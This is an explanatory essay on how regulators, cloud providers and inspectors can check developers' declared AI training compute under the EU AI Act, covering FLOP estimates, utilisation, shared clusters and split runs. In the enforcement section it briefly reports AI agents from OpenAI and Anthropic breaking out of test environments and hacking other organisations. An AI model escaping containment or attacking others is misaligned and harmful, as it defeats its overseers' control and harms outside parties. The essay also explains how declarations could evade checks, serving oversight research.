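# Verifying declared training compute on shared clusters without instrumenting the workload

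## What is declared, and what a verifier can see

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, took roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers calculate and declare this number themselves, and laws and proposed treaties attach duties to it. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor, a cloud provider or another state, may therefore want to check the number. This is difficult because the developer rarely wants to give outsiders access to the training code, and the chips that trained the model may have done other work in the same weeks.

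A model of this kind is a neural network, a long chain of calculations with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a forward pass runs text through the network in small pieces called tokens. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer queries, needs only forward passes. Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

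A developer must count some inference as training compute and may leave out some training. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, counts the inference that generates private synthetic training data, even for samples that the developer discards. A developer may leave out failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score another model's outputs. So a verifier who could perfectly sort every operation on a cluster into training and inference would still not have the declared number.

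### Two estimates of one number

The hardware-based estimate starts from the machines. If N chips run for L seconds, each has a peak rate of H FLOP/s, and the job achieves a share U of that peak (its utilisation), then

C = N × L × H × U.

The parameter-based estimate starts from the model. It holds for a dense transformer, the standard design for language models in the version where every parameter helps to process every token. With P parameters and D training tokens,

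C ≈ 6 × P × D.

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass uses 2, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, so it adds 4. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* follows the chip makers in counting a multiply-and-add as two operations. Some software tools count it as one, which would halve the result.

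The formula ignores the compute used by attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. That compute grows with the length of the text, but omitting it usually matters little. For Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP using a detailed count. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, P is the number of parameters active per token.

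The Commission's annex applies both methods to real but unnamed models. One language model had 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another model used 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 accelerators, according to its documentation. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

### A cluster of 100,000 GPUs

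One example can carry most of the later arithmetic. Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s that trains a single model for 30 days at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 2,592,000 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A dense model with 400 billion parameters would reach the same total after training on about 43 trillion tokens. The cluster size is realistic, since xAI's cluster in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100s in July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues.

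NVIDIA lists a peak rate of 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic on the SXM version of the H100, but according to a footnote in its datasheet, this rate assumes sparsity, a technique that sets half of the parameters to zero in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip them. An estimate for ordinary training should use the "dense" peak, the rate without sparsity, which is half as high, or about 989 TFLOP/s. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the dense peak, while the Commission counts an operation as one operation at any precision. A verifier who does not know the number format can therefore be wrong by a factor of two about how many operations the cluster could have performed.

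Utilisation is the least certain of the four inputs. Chips run below their peak speed because they wait for data from memory and because some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, which would give 5.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the example cluster. Recent reports give figures near the bottom of that range. Pretraining in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ran at a steady 21% on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, or 18% when the average includes the slow steps after restarts. A text-to-video training run in *Innata-0* (2026) reached 25% or 31%, depending on whether the count included a frozen auxiliary network that also had to run. Neither run is similar enough to a 100,000-GPU language-model job to be conclusive, but 40% looks high by comparison. At 21%, the example cluster would produce 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

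The usual measure of U is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines as tokens per second, times the operations each token requires, divided by the peak rate. When MFU is put into the hardware-based formula, the peak rate and the number of chips cancel, leaving total tokens times operations per token, which is the parameter-based estimate. If a developer supplies an MFU figure calculated from its own P and token count, the two estimates agree by construction, so their agreement is no evidence that either is correct. The hardware-based estimate is a separate check only if the utilisation comes from some other measurement.

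### Operations required and operations executed

MFU counts model FLOP, the operations the training algorithm requires. The number of hardware operations is the total the chips execute, which can be higher.

Recomputation is the standard cause of the gap. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again during the backward pass. Recomputing everything adds roughly one forward pass, which raises the operations per parameter per token from 6 to 8, a third more work for the same model. Selective recomputation adds far less work. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports a one-trillion-parameter model that trained at 56.3% utilisation measured in model FLOP and 57.0% measured in hardware operations, a gap of about 1%.

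It is largely settled that a declaration need not include recomputation. The Commission lets developers leave it out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes the same position in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, because the extra operations save memory and add nothing to what the model can do. Physical measurement, however, includes recomputation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) count hardware operations because every operation a chip executes uses energy, whatever its purpose.

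So the declaration counts model FLOP while the meter counts the operations the chips execute, although both are labelled "FLOP". The two figures match in the example above because it assumes that the run recomputes nothing. With full recomputation, the chips would execute about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations for the same 1.0 × 10²⁶ model FLOP, and an honest developer would appear to have left out about a quarter of the work. A verifier has to know the recomputation scheme, or allow for it, before comparing the two figures.

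### What sharing does to the total

The hardware-based formula assumes that all N chips do nothing but the training run for all L seconds. This assumption fails on a shared cluster, where inference or other users' jobs run alongside training. If 30,000 of the 100,000 GPUs spend the month answering users' queries, the training run uses about 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Applying the formula to the whole cluster still gives 1.0 × 10²⁶, which is 43% too high.

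That is the easy case, because each chip stays on one job. Chips can also switch jobs during the month, or run two at once (an operator can partition one H100 into as many as seven instances). Erben and colleagues note that when a chip runs several processes, its utilisation figure cannot be divided among them and does not distinguish 16-bit training from 8-bit inference. They think such sharing is probably rare in frontier training, because managing the memory is difficult. Where it occurs, they would apply the peak rate of the smallest number format and accept that this may overstate the total.

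Background load is everything on the cluster other than the declared training run, including idle consumption. Some of it is the developer's own research, which the Commission's rules rightly leave out of the count. Estimating the run's compute by subtracting the background load from the cluster's total requires knowing how large that load is, and a developer that wants a smaller declared figure benefits from overstating it. Erben and colleagues mention a cleaner arrangement, in which developers use separate hardware for work that counts toward the declared figure and work that does not, though they add that this may slow communication between the two.

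The parameter-based estimate avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the cluster. But developers may treat P and D as trade secrets, and a verifier can't check a declared token count from outside the job.

### Three positions for a verifier

How much of this a verifier can untangle depends on where the verifier stands.

In the first position, a regulator has only documents supplied by the developer. These give the declared total, perhaps the inputs to both formulas, and perhaps a figure for energy consumption. The regulator can check whether the figures are consistent with each other. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates would not detect fraudulent reporting, and that for a direct check, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

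A cloud provider has better evidence in records that the developer did not write. For billing and operations, it already logs how many accelerators a customer rented, for how long, and how the network connects them. These records show what the customer could have run, so they put an upper limit on the training run's compute but don't show how much it used. They lose much of their value when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company or close partners, because the provider is then hardly an outside verifier.

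The third position is at the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Kimpson, Baker and Graham add instruments that stand apart from the chips and pick up their electricity use, electromagnetic emissions, sound or heat. Their companion paper, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), tests how well a passive meter can detect training from facility-level power without relying on the operator's word. An on-site verifier can measure the physical effects of all the work in the building, declared or not, but the readings don't identify the workload, and energy used for training looks much like energy used for inference.

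These are positions and not institutions. A regulator with powers of inspection could occupy the first and the third at once.

None of the three requires instrumentation, meaning measurement built into the training job, or into the chips and links that run it, to record the job's operations or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three technical layers of verification. Chips that log traces of their own activity and taps that intercept data passing between chips are both instrumentation by this definition. The third layer, analogue sensors such as power meters, is not.

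Collecting GPU telemetry comes close to instrumenting the workload but does not cross that line. Telemetry consists of readings of a chip's physical state, such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, and does not record the job's code or data. Counting the job's arithmetic instructions, by contrast, would be instrumentation. An observer can still infer a good deal from telemetry. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier studies that sorted workloads by their telemetry, and others in which a program on the same machine recovered a model's architecture from power and energy counters. But a single reading might show only that a GPU drew 600 watts with its memory nearly full, not which program was responsible. Telemetry is also hard to trust because, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, the readings come from silicon that the operator controls, and the tamper-resistant channels that would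 make them reliable do not exist yet. A meter on the power feed stays outside the job and does not depend on the operator, but it provides coarser information.

### Is the figure right, and did anything else run?

Checking a declaration means establishing whether the declared figure is right and whether anything else ran that no declaration covers. It is easy to answer one question and assume that both are settled. Erben and colleagues treat under-reported runs and unreported runs as separate failures. Baker and colleagues similarly separate verifying declared uses of compute from ruling out undeclared ones, and they split the second task into accounting for known data centres and finding hidden ones. Finding hidden sites is a matter for chip tracking and intelligence work, so "undeclared compute" here means operations on a known cluster that no declaration covers.

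Suppose the developer declares that a training run on the example cluster used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that the remaining 4 × 10²⁵ was inference. A verifier might confirm every step of the declared run and still not know whether the rest was inference or a second model. A trustworthy measurement of the cluster's total would not show whether the declared figure for the run is correct, because the total is the same however the developer divides it. But the two questions are linked. If the training run really took 8 × 10²⁵, the missing 2 × 10²⁵ ran on the same chips in the same month, and the developer must have described it as something else. Under-reporting a run on a shared cluster therefore also leaves compute undeclared, so a method built to detect undeclared compute can expose a false figure for the declared run.

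Few methods try both to confirm the declared computation and to check for undeclared computation. In their work on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared computation took place and ask how much more could have run alongside it without showing in the power reading. They leave confirming the declared work to other techniques, such as re-execution, in which a verifier reruns part of that work and compares the results.

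## The EU AI Act: comparing a declared figure with other estimates

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act concerns general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If training one took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, the Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. Its developer, whom the Act calls the provider, must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can still argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as risky on other grounds, so the threshold determines which side has to make the case.

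Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must include the information needed to show this. Article 53 and Annex XI also require the developer to keep technical documentation and provide it on request. This documentation covers the compute used, the training time, the model's design and its "known or estimated" energy consumption. The documentation duty starts far below the notification threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP, though some open-source models are exempt from the basic duties. So the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for a model's compute figure even if the developer considers the model below the notification threshold.

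If a notification arrives before training starts, the figure in it is a forecast. Erben and colleagues recommend notifying when the developer commits its chips to the run, usually no more than two weeks before the start. By then the developer has finished its small-scale tests and can state the cluster's specification, the number format, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest duration it plans for. They want a second, fuller submission after training, which would also let the regulator compare the forecast with the outcome.

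The US thresholds are ten times higher. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations before President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and California's SB 53 uses the same number.

### The error that the Commission accepts

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates but let a developer use any method. The result must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must also document its method, its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

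With a 30% margin of error, a declared 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 0.63 × 10²⁵ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. A developer could therefore honestly declare any figure between about 0.77 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁵ for a model that is actually above the 10²⁵ threshold.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so documentation for many older models is not due yet.

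The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the questions concerned safety, security and outside evaluation of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. By December it was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, but the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing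 the replies.

None of these cases depends on a compute figure, so it is still unclear how the AI Office would test one. But a developer that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request risks a fine for the answer itself, according to Mondaq.

### The concordance check

Erben and colleagues propose checking a declaration by comparing estimates based on different inputs. The developer reports a hardware-based and a parameter-based figure, and the regulator looks for a gap between them. The regulator can then calculate a third figure from the energy the training consumed. If the figures don't match, it asks for a justification of each estimate and the inputs: chip count, duration, utilisation, parameters and tokens.

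If one training run occupies the whole cluster of 100,000 H100s from the earlier example for 12 days at 40% utilisation, the hardware-based estimate is 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model has 400 billion parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens, the parameter-based estimate is also 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A third estimate uses energy. With illustrative figures of 40 gigawatt-hours for the run and 1.4 kilowatts for each GPU, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, dividing the energy by the power gives 28.6 million GPU-hours. The cluster accumulates 28.8 million GPU-hours in 12 days. Multiplying the energy-based GPU-hours by the peak rate and the utilisation also gives 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

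The third estimate is less independent than it looks. Energy consumption replaces the chip count and the duration in the hardware-based formula, but the utilisation still has to come from somewhere, and the obvious source is the developer. If it is the developer's own MFU figure, the energy estimate inherits the circularity described earlier and tests only the declared GPU-hours. (Inferring operations from a chip's power draw is a different method, with its own experiments.)

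Annex XI also allows energy consumption to be estimated, and a developer could have derived that estimate from its compute figure. Agreement between the two would then not be evidence that the compute figure is correct. Erben and colleagues require sufficiently granular energy data, which is hard to get on a shared cluster because the electricity meter also covers the background load. Someone, normally the developer, has to divide the energy between training and everything else.

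Erben and colleagues consider the check highly feasible because the Act already entitles the regulator to the inputs. But it is still only a proposal. The Commission did not require both estimates, so a developer can comply by reporting one figure from one method. The AI Office would have to request the rest to make the comparison.

### How large a gap is suspicious

Honest estimates rarely match exactly. For 23 models in Epoch AI's database, Erben and colleagues find that the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They cite earlier work that puts the largest ordinary difference at a factor of 2, but given that standard deviation, a few of the 23 pairs probably differed by more. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of 10 between a developer's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance.

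Suppose the developer of the run above, which used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, declares 0.9 × 10²⁵, just under the EU threshold. An energy estimate that assumes normal utilisation would be about 4.4 times the declared figure. Ordinary error can't plausibly account for that gap, because performing only 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 28.8 million GPU-hours would mean that the chips ran at 9% utilisation, less than half the usual minimum of 20%. However, the gap is also less than half of a tenfold one.

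A false figure just below the threshold would stay within the tenfold mark for any model trained with up to almost 10²⁶ FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B falls well inside that range. Erben and colleagues do not derive the factor of ten, but they remark that compute thresholds work on the scale of orders of magnitude, so mistaking 2 × 10²⁵ for 4 × 10²⁵ changes little. That is fair when both figures lie on the same side of the threshold, but here the declared figure would be below it and the true figure above it.

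A better use of the numbers would be to request detailed inputs when the gap exceeds a factor of 2, and to treat the gap itself as evidence when it exceeds a factor of 10. The proposal allows this, since it also counts a mismatch with other disclosed information as evidence.

Averaging the two estimates helps more than the tenfold mark does, provided that one of them was made honestly. Erben and colleagues propose comparing the average with the threshold, but their main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the product), while their annex uses the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower figure. For estimates of 4 × 10²⁵ and 0.9 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 1.9 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 1.5 × 10²⁵, both above the threshold. The geometric mean is safer because, with one estimate at 4 × 10²⁵, it stays above the threshold until the two differ by a factor of 16, which is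 already past the tenfold mark. The harmonic mean falls below the threshold at a factor of 7.

### What the figure has to include

Some gaps between a declared figure and another estimate come from different definitions of training compute, not from error or fraud. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exclusions. Erben and colleagues would count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a wider rule that counts everything that goes into developing the final system, except work that only reduces risks to society and open resources that the developer obtained for free.

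The table applies these rules to the run of 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Effect of counting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Leave out | Leave out (the formula 6 × P × D omits it) | Count | Up to 1.4 × 10²⁵ more |
| Discarded branches | Leave out | Leave out | Count | 2 × 10²⁵ more if a first attempt failed halfway |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, with rejected samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count | 0.7 × 10²⁵ more in the example below |
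| Generation during reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count | At least a third more for that phase |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Leave out | Count | The teacher's whole training compute |

The row on synthetic data assumes that 5% of the 17 trillion training tokens are synthetic, that a model of the same size generated them, and that the developer kept one sample in ten, as in the Commission's example. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. Because the developer generates ten tokens for each one kept, generation takes 20 FLOP per parameter for each token kept, more than three times as much as training on it. If the developer publishes the data, however, the Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate it, because nobody could distinguish the data from other public data.

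Erben and colleagues would exclude all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because the data remains useful for training other models and the compute needed per sample depends on how many samples the developer rejects. They concede that this is hard to reconcile with recital 111 of the Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards training compute.

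In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task, and training then strengthens whatever worked. The attempts depend on the model's current state, so Erben and colleagues count the compute used to generate them. The Commission's annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but its general rule covers it. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues estimate that generating a move took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took 10¹¹, so leaving out generation would have removed more than 99% of the total. The effect is less extreme for language models, where generation adds only a third to the compute for training on the attempts if the model trains on all of them, and more if some are discarded. But the distinction between these attempts and synthetic data is narrow. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, the same kind of forward pass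 counts when it feeds the current training loop but not when it produces a dataset that other models could use.

Casper and colleagues argue that excluding recomputation and discarded branches would let developers leave substantial parts of their work uncounted. Erben and colleagues defend excluding discarded branches by comparing failed experiments to earlier research, which benefits the whole field and isn't attributed to any particular model. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research is a grey area but are firmer about distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 omits the training of DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 partly learned. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final text leaves out the compute that trained the teacher.

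The rule for counting compute in combined models has the largest effect, though it gets less attention. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the compute of the largest component, or 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission counts the compute that trained all the combined weights, or 10²⁶ FLOP, so two people could honestly report figures that differ by a factor of ten.

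As with recomputation, any other excluded work still adds to chip-hours and energy use, so an honest developer with a lot of it will show a gap between its hardware-based and parameter-based figures. Casper and colleagues suggest an auditable report that lists each activity, its compute and the reason for any exemption. The regulator could use this list to reconcile the two figures item by item. Erben and colleagues propose a lighter requirement, without detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20% of the total.

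### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

A regulator can also estimate compute from the finished model's performance, without any inputs from the developer. A language model's error in predicting unseen text falls smoothly as its parameters, training data and compute grow, and models with a lower error tend to have higher average scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator use these scores to infer how much compute a model of that quality would normally need, then investigate models that do unusually well for their declared figure. They mention spot checks on models that developers declare to be clearly below the threshold. The method would also work on an undeclared model, as long as the regulator can test it.

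Estimating compute from capability is difficult because better data, designs and training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach the same capability. If a certain average score took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years ago and takes 0.9 × 10²⁵ today, a regulator relying on the old relationship would suspect an honest developer of under-reporting by a factor of 4.4. A developer that really had under-reported by that much could claim to have become more efficient, and the regulator would struggle to refute the claim.

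Keeping the relationship up to date requires measuring the efficiency gains. Erben and colleagues say that experiments at frontier scale are prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. Using recent models of known compute as a reference would be cheaper, but most of those compute figures are themselves declared, so widespread under-reporting would distort the reference as well.

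Scores can also rise with hardly any extra compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% as much compute as the original training. Distillation has a similar effect, though the developer may have followed the rules exactly, since the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model. Using many benchmarks helps, because compute predicts average performance better than performance on any single task. A developer can still lower the estimate by making a model score below its real ability.

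A surprisingly good score is a reason to request documents, but it is weak evidence of a false declaration. Efficiency gains could easily explain a gap of 4.4.

### False figures that agree

Erben and colleagues admit that a developer can pass the concordance check by supplying consistent false inputs. They think comparing several developers would make the check somewhat more reliable but would not give complete assurance. It helps to have information that the developer did not write. Public statements about chip purchases are one source, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners. Executive Order 14110 was a partial step towards this, requiring companies to report clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the size of the 100,000-GPU example. Such a map shows what a developer could have run. It would expose a declaration too large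 for the developer's hardware, but a fraudulent declaration is more likely to be too small.

Whistleblowers can report what actually ran. An engineer who knows the real token count, or who saw the training job use twice the declared number of chips, can contradict declared figures even when they are consistent with each other. Erben and colleagues want protected channels for employees of developers and cloud providers. The AI Office has since opened one. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes it as a secure inbox for people with a professional connection to a developer, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. The AI Office's ordinary complaints tool is unsuitable because it excludes the duties of general-purpose model developers under Articles 53 to 55 and requires complainants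 to identify themselves.

A tip mainly helps the AI Office decide which inputs to ask for. If the developer then repeats the false figure, it risks a fine for a misleading answer. But a tip doesn't measure compute, and a regulator can't count on getting one when it needs it. Erben and colleagues turn to the cloud provider for an outside record that doesn't depend on tips, since the provider logs a customer's chip-hours for billing.

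## Cloud providers' records of a customer's compute

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, introduced the idea of checking a developer's figure against its cloud provider's records. It compares cloud providers to banks, which identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. A customer that rents enough accelerators to train a frontier model would tell the provider what it was using them for, such as training several small models rather than one large one. The provider would compare the answer with its own records. It could contact the regulator only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so most customers' data would never leave the provider.

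The US government had already begun to implement part of the proposal when it was written. Executive Order 14110 required cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report any that trained very large models, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules to implement these requirements. American developers had to report their own training runs, but the order included no method for checking those reports. Erben and colleagues have since applied the proposal to the EU AI Act. In their view, cloud providers already have much of the data and expertise, and the harder problems are legal.

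### What a cloud provider already records

Heim and colleagues worked out what cloud providers hold from interviews with six of them and from published privacy policies.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it adds to an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Every cloud provider, for billing | Three of the four inputs to the hardware-based formula |
| Network layout | Every cloud provider | Which chips could have worked on the same job |
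| Data traffic between machines | At least some | Which chips probably did work together |
| Power drawn by each machine | At least some | How hard the chips worked |
| Core activity and memory traffic | Some | A closer estimate of the operations |
| Code, training data and settings | Normally none, by design | What the job actually was |

The billing records are the most trustworthy because customers can hardly alter them. Customers can distort the physical readings, though Heim and colleagues expect this to make their jobs less efficient. On "bare metal" rentals, where the customer runs all the software, the cloud provider has difficulty reading chip activity but still controls the network.

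Cloud providers' records solve part of the sharing problem. Heim and colleagues assume that large AI jobs run on machines that customers don't share. If ten customers each rent a tenth of the 100,000-GPU example cluster, the records show which 10,000 chips each customer held, but not how the customer divided them between training and other work.

### The theoretical estimate

The theoretical estimate multiplies the rented chips by the hours, the peak rate and an assumed utilisation. It is the hardware-based formula, with the developer's figures for chips and time replaced by the cloud provider's. For a customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the total at the full 16-bit peak rate is

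10,000 × 2,592,000 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At 40% utilisation it is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3% above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The first figure is 2.6 times the threshold.

Heim and colleagues describe the theoretical estimate as an upper limit, but it is certain to be one only if it assumes the full peak rate. A job that ran at 50% utilisation would use 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the limit calculated at 40%. A cloud provider that assumed 39% would place the same customer just below the threshold. For 8-bit arithmetic, the limit at the full peak rate rises to 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

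A ceiling this loose can still rule out some customers. Even in 8-bit arithmetic at the full peak rate, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1.4 million H100-hours, so a customer that has rented fewer cannot have crossed the threshold on that cloud. The customer in the example has rented 7.2 million, so it cannot be ruled out this way.

For the largest developers, the ceiling is too high to rule anything out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about four hours.

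### The empirical estimate

The empirical estimate uses measurements instead of the assumed utilisation. On-chip counters of arithmetic instructions would be the most direct source, but reading them counts as instrumentation. The other sources are memory traffic, power and network activity.

The cloud provider can convert memory traffic into FLOP only if it knows how many operations the job performs for each byte it moves. If each of the 10,000 H100s moved 1 terabyte per second and performed 350 operations per byte, for example, it would run at 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 35% of its peak, and the customer's total for the month would be 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 400 operations per byte, the total would be 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold instead of below it. The number of operations per byte depends on the program, which the cloud provider can't see.

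A chip draws more power as it works harder, but not in proportion, so estimating compute from power requires calibration for each type of chip. Network activity is less useful for estimating the number of operations than for identifying which chips belong to the same job, because chips that train one model together have to exchange updates. If only 7,000 of the 10,000 GPUs exchange data with each other, the estimate for the training run at 40% utilisation falls from 1.03 × 10²⁵ to 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

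When a customer does other work on the same chips, even an accurate measurement of its compute gives only an upper limit on the training run. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2025 went to research and development, so a perfect measurement of everything it rented would have been roughly twice the compute it used for research and training combined.

It is therefore easier to use an upper limit to rule out a run above the threshold than to show that one took place. If the measured total is 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no run confined to those chips and that month crossed 10²⁵ FLOP. If the total is above the threshold, the cloud provider can ask the customer what else it ran, or try to classify the jobs from their physical readings, although the accuracy of such classification on real clusters is still uncertain.

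### Runs spread over several cloud providers

When a training run is spread over several cloud providers, each provider's records give a ceiling on only its part of the compute. Adding these together gives a valid ceiling for the whole run if the regulator knows about all the providers.

Renting from several companies is normal. Epoch AI's data covers five frontier developers:

- OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.
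- Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.
- Meta mostly uses its own chips but has signed deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius.
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, mostly uses chips that SpaceX owns and has also rented from Oracle.
- Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips.

Four of the five developers have arrangements with more than one supplier, so a regulator can't treat that as a sign of evasion. But these figures are for capacity and don't show that any developer split a single training run between suppliers.

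Seven companies supply all the rented capacity named in the list, so a regulator would have few companies to deal with. Heim and colleagues expected the small number of large cloud providers to make splitting a training run among them difficult. They argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten cloud providers to keep each part of a next-generation run below it. Having few providers makes splitting hard for runs far above a threshold, but much less so for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only twice the EU's threshold.

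Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could detect split training runs if they can recognise which jobs might be training. The classification can be rough, because an inspector would sort out false alarms. Providers must also verify who their customers are and report large jobs to one another or to a central body, possibly under coded identifiers. Seferis and Fist describe this reporting as only partly in place. They also assume that fewer than ten companies can host a frontier run, which fits Epoch AI's data, and that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They reason from these assumptions and do not test the approach on real cloud records.

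They concede that the method fails in one case, when the parts of a run train almost independently and exchange very little data. This matters most for large developers. A regulator can add up everything a customer rents without knowing about data traffic, but for a company of OpenAI's size the total is far above any current threshold. To find a single run within that total, the regulator has to know which rentals were used together, and data traffic is the main clue.

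That clue may be getting weaker. Seferis and Fist considered experiments in which developers cut communication between sites about 500-fold while training models with up to a billion parameters. They thought that even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic at frontier scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. INTELLECT-1, one of the runs described in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes.

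These models are still small, and nobody knows whether the methods will work at the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if they do, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) already rates monitoring internet traffic as probably ineffective against a determined developer, and favours measures such as chip tracking and whistleblower programmes.

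### Developers that own their cloud

For Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, most of the relevant records belong to the developer's own corporate group. No outside company sends a bill, and outsiders know little about how each group divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that 33% to 80% of Meta's working chips went to its AI lab in 2025, with the rest going to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements.

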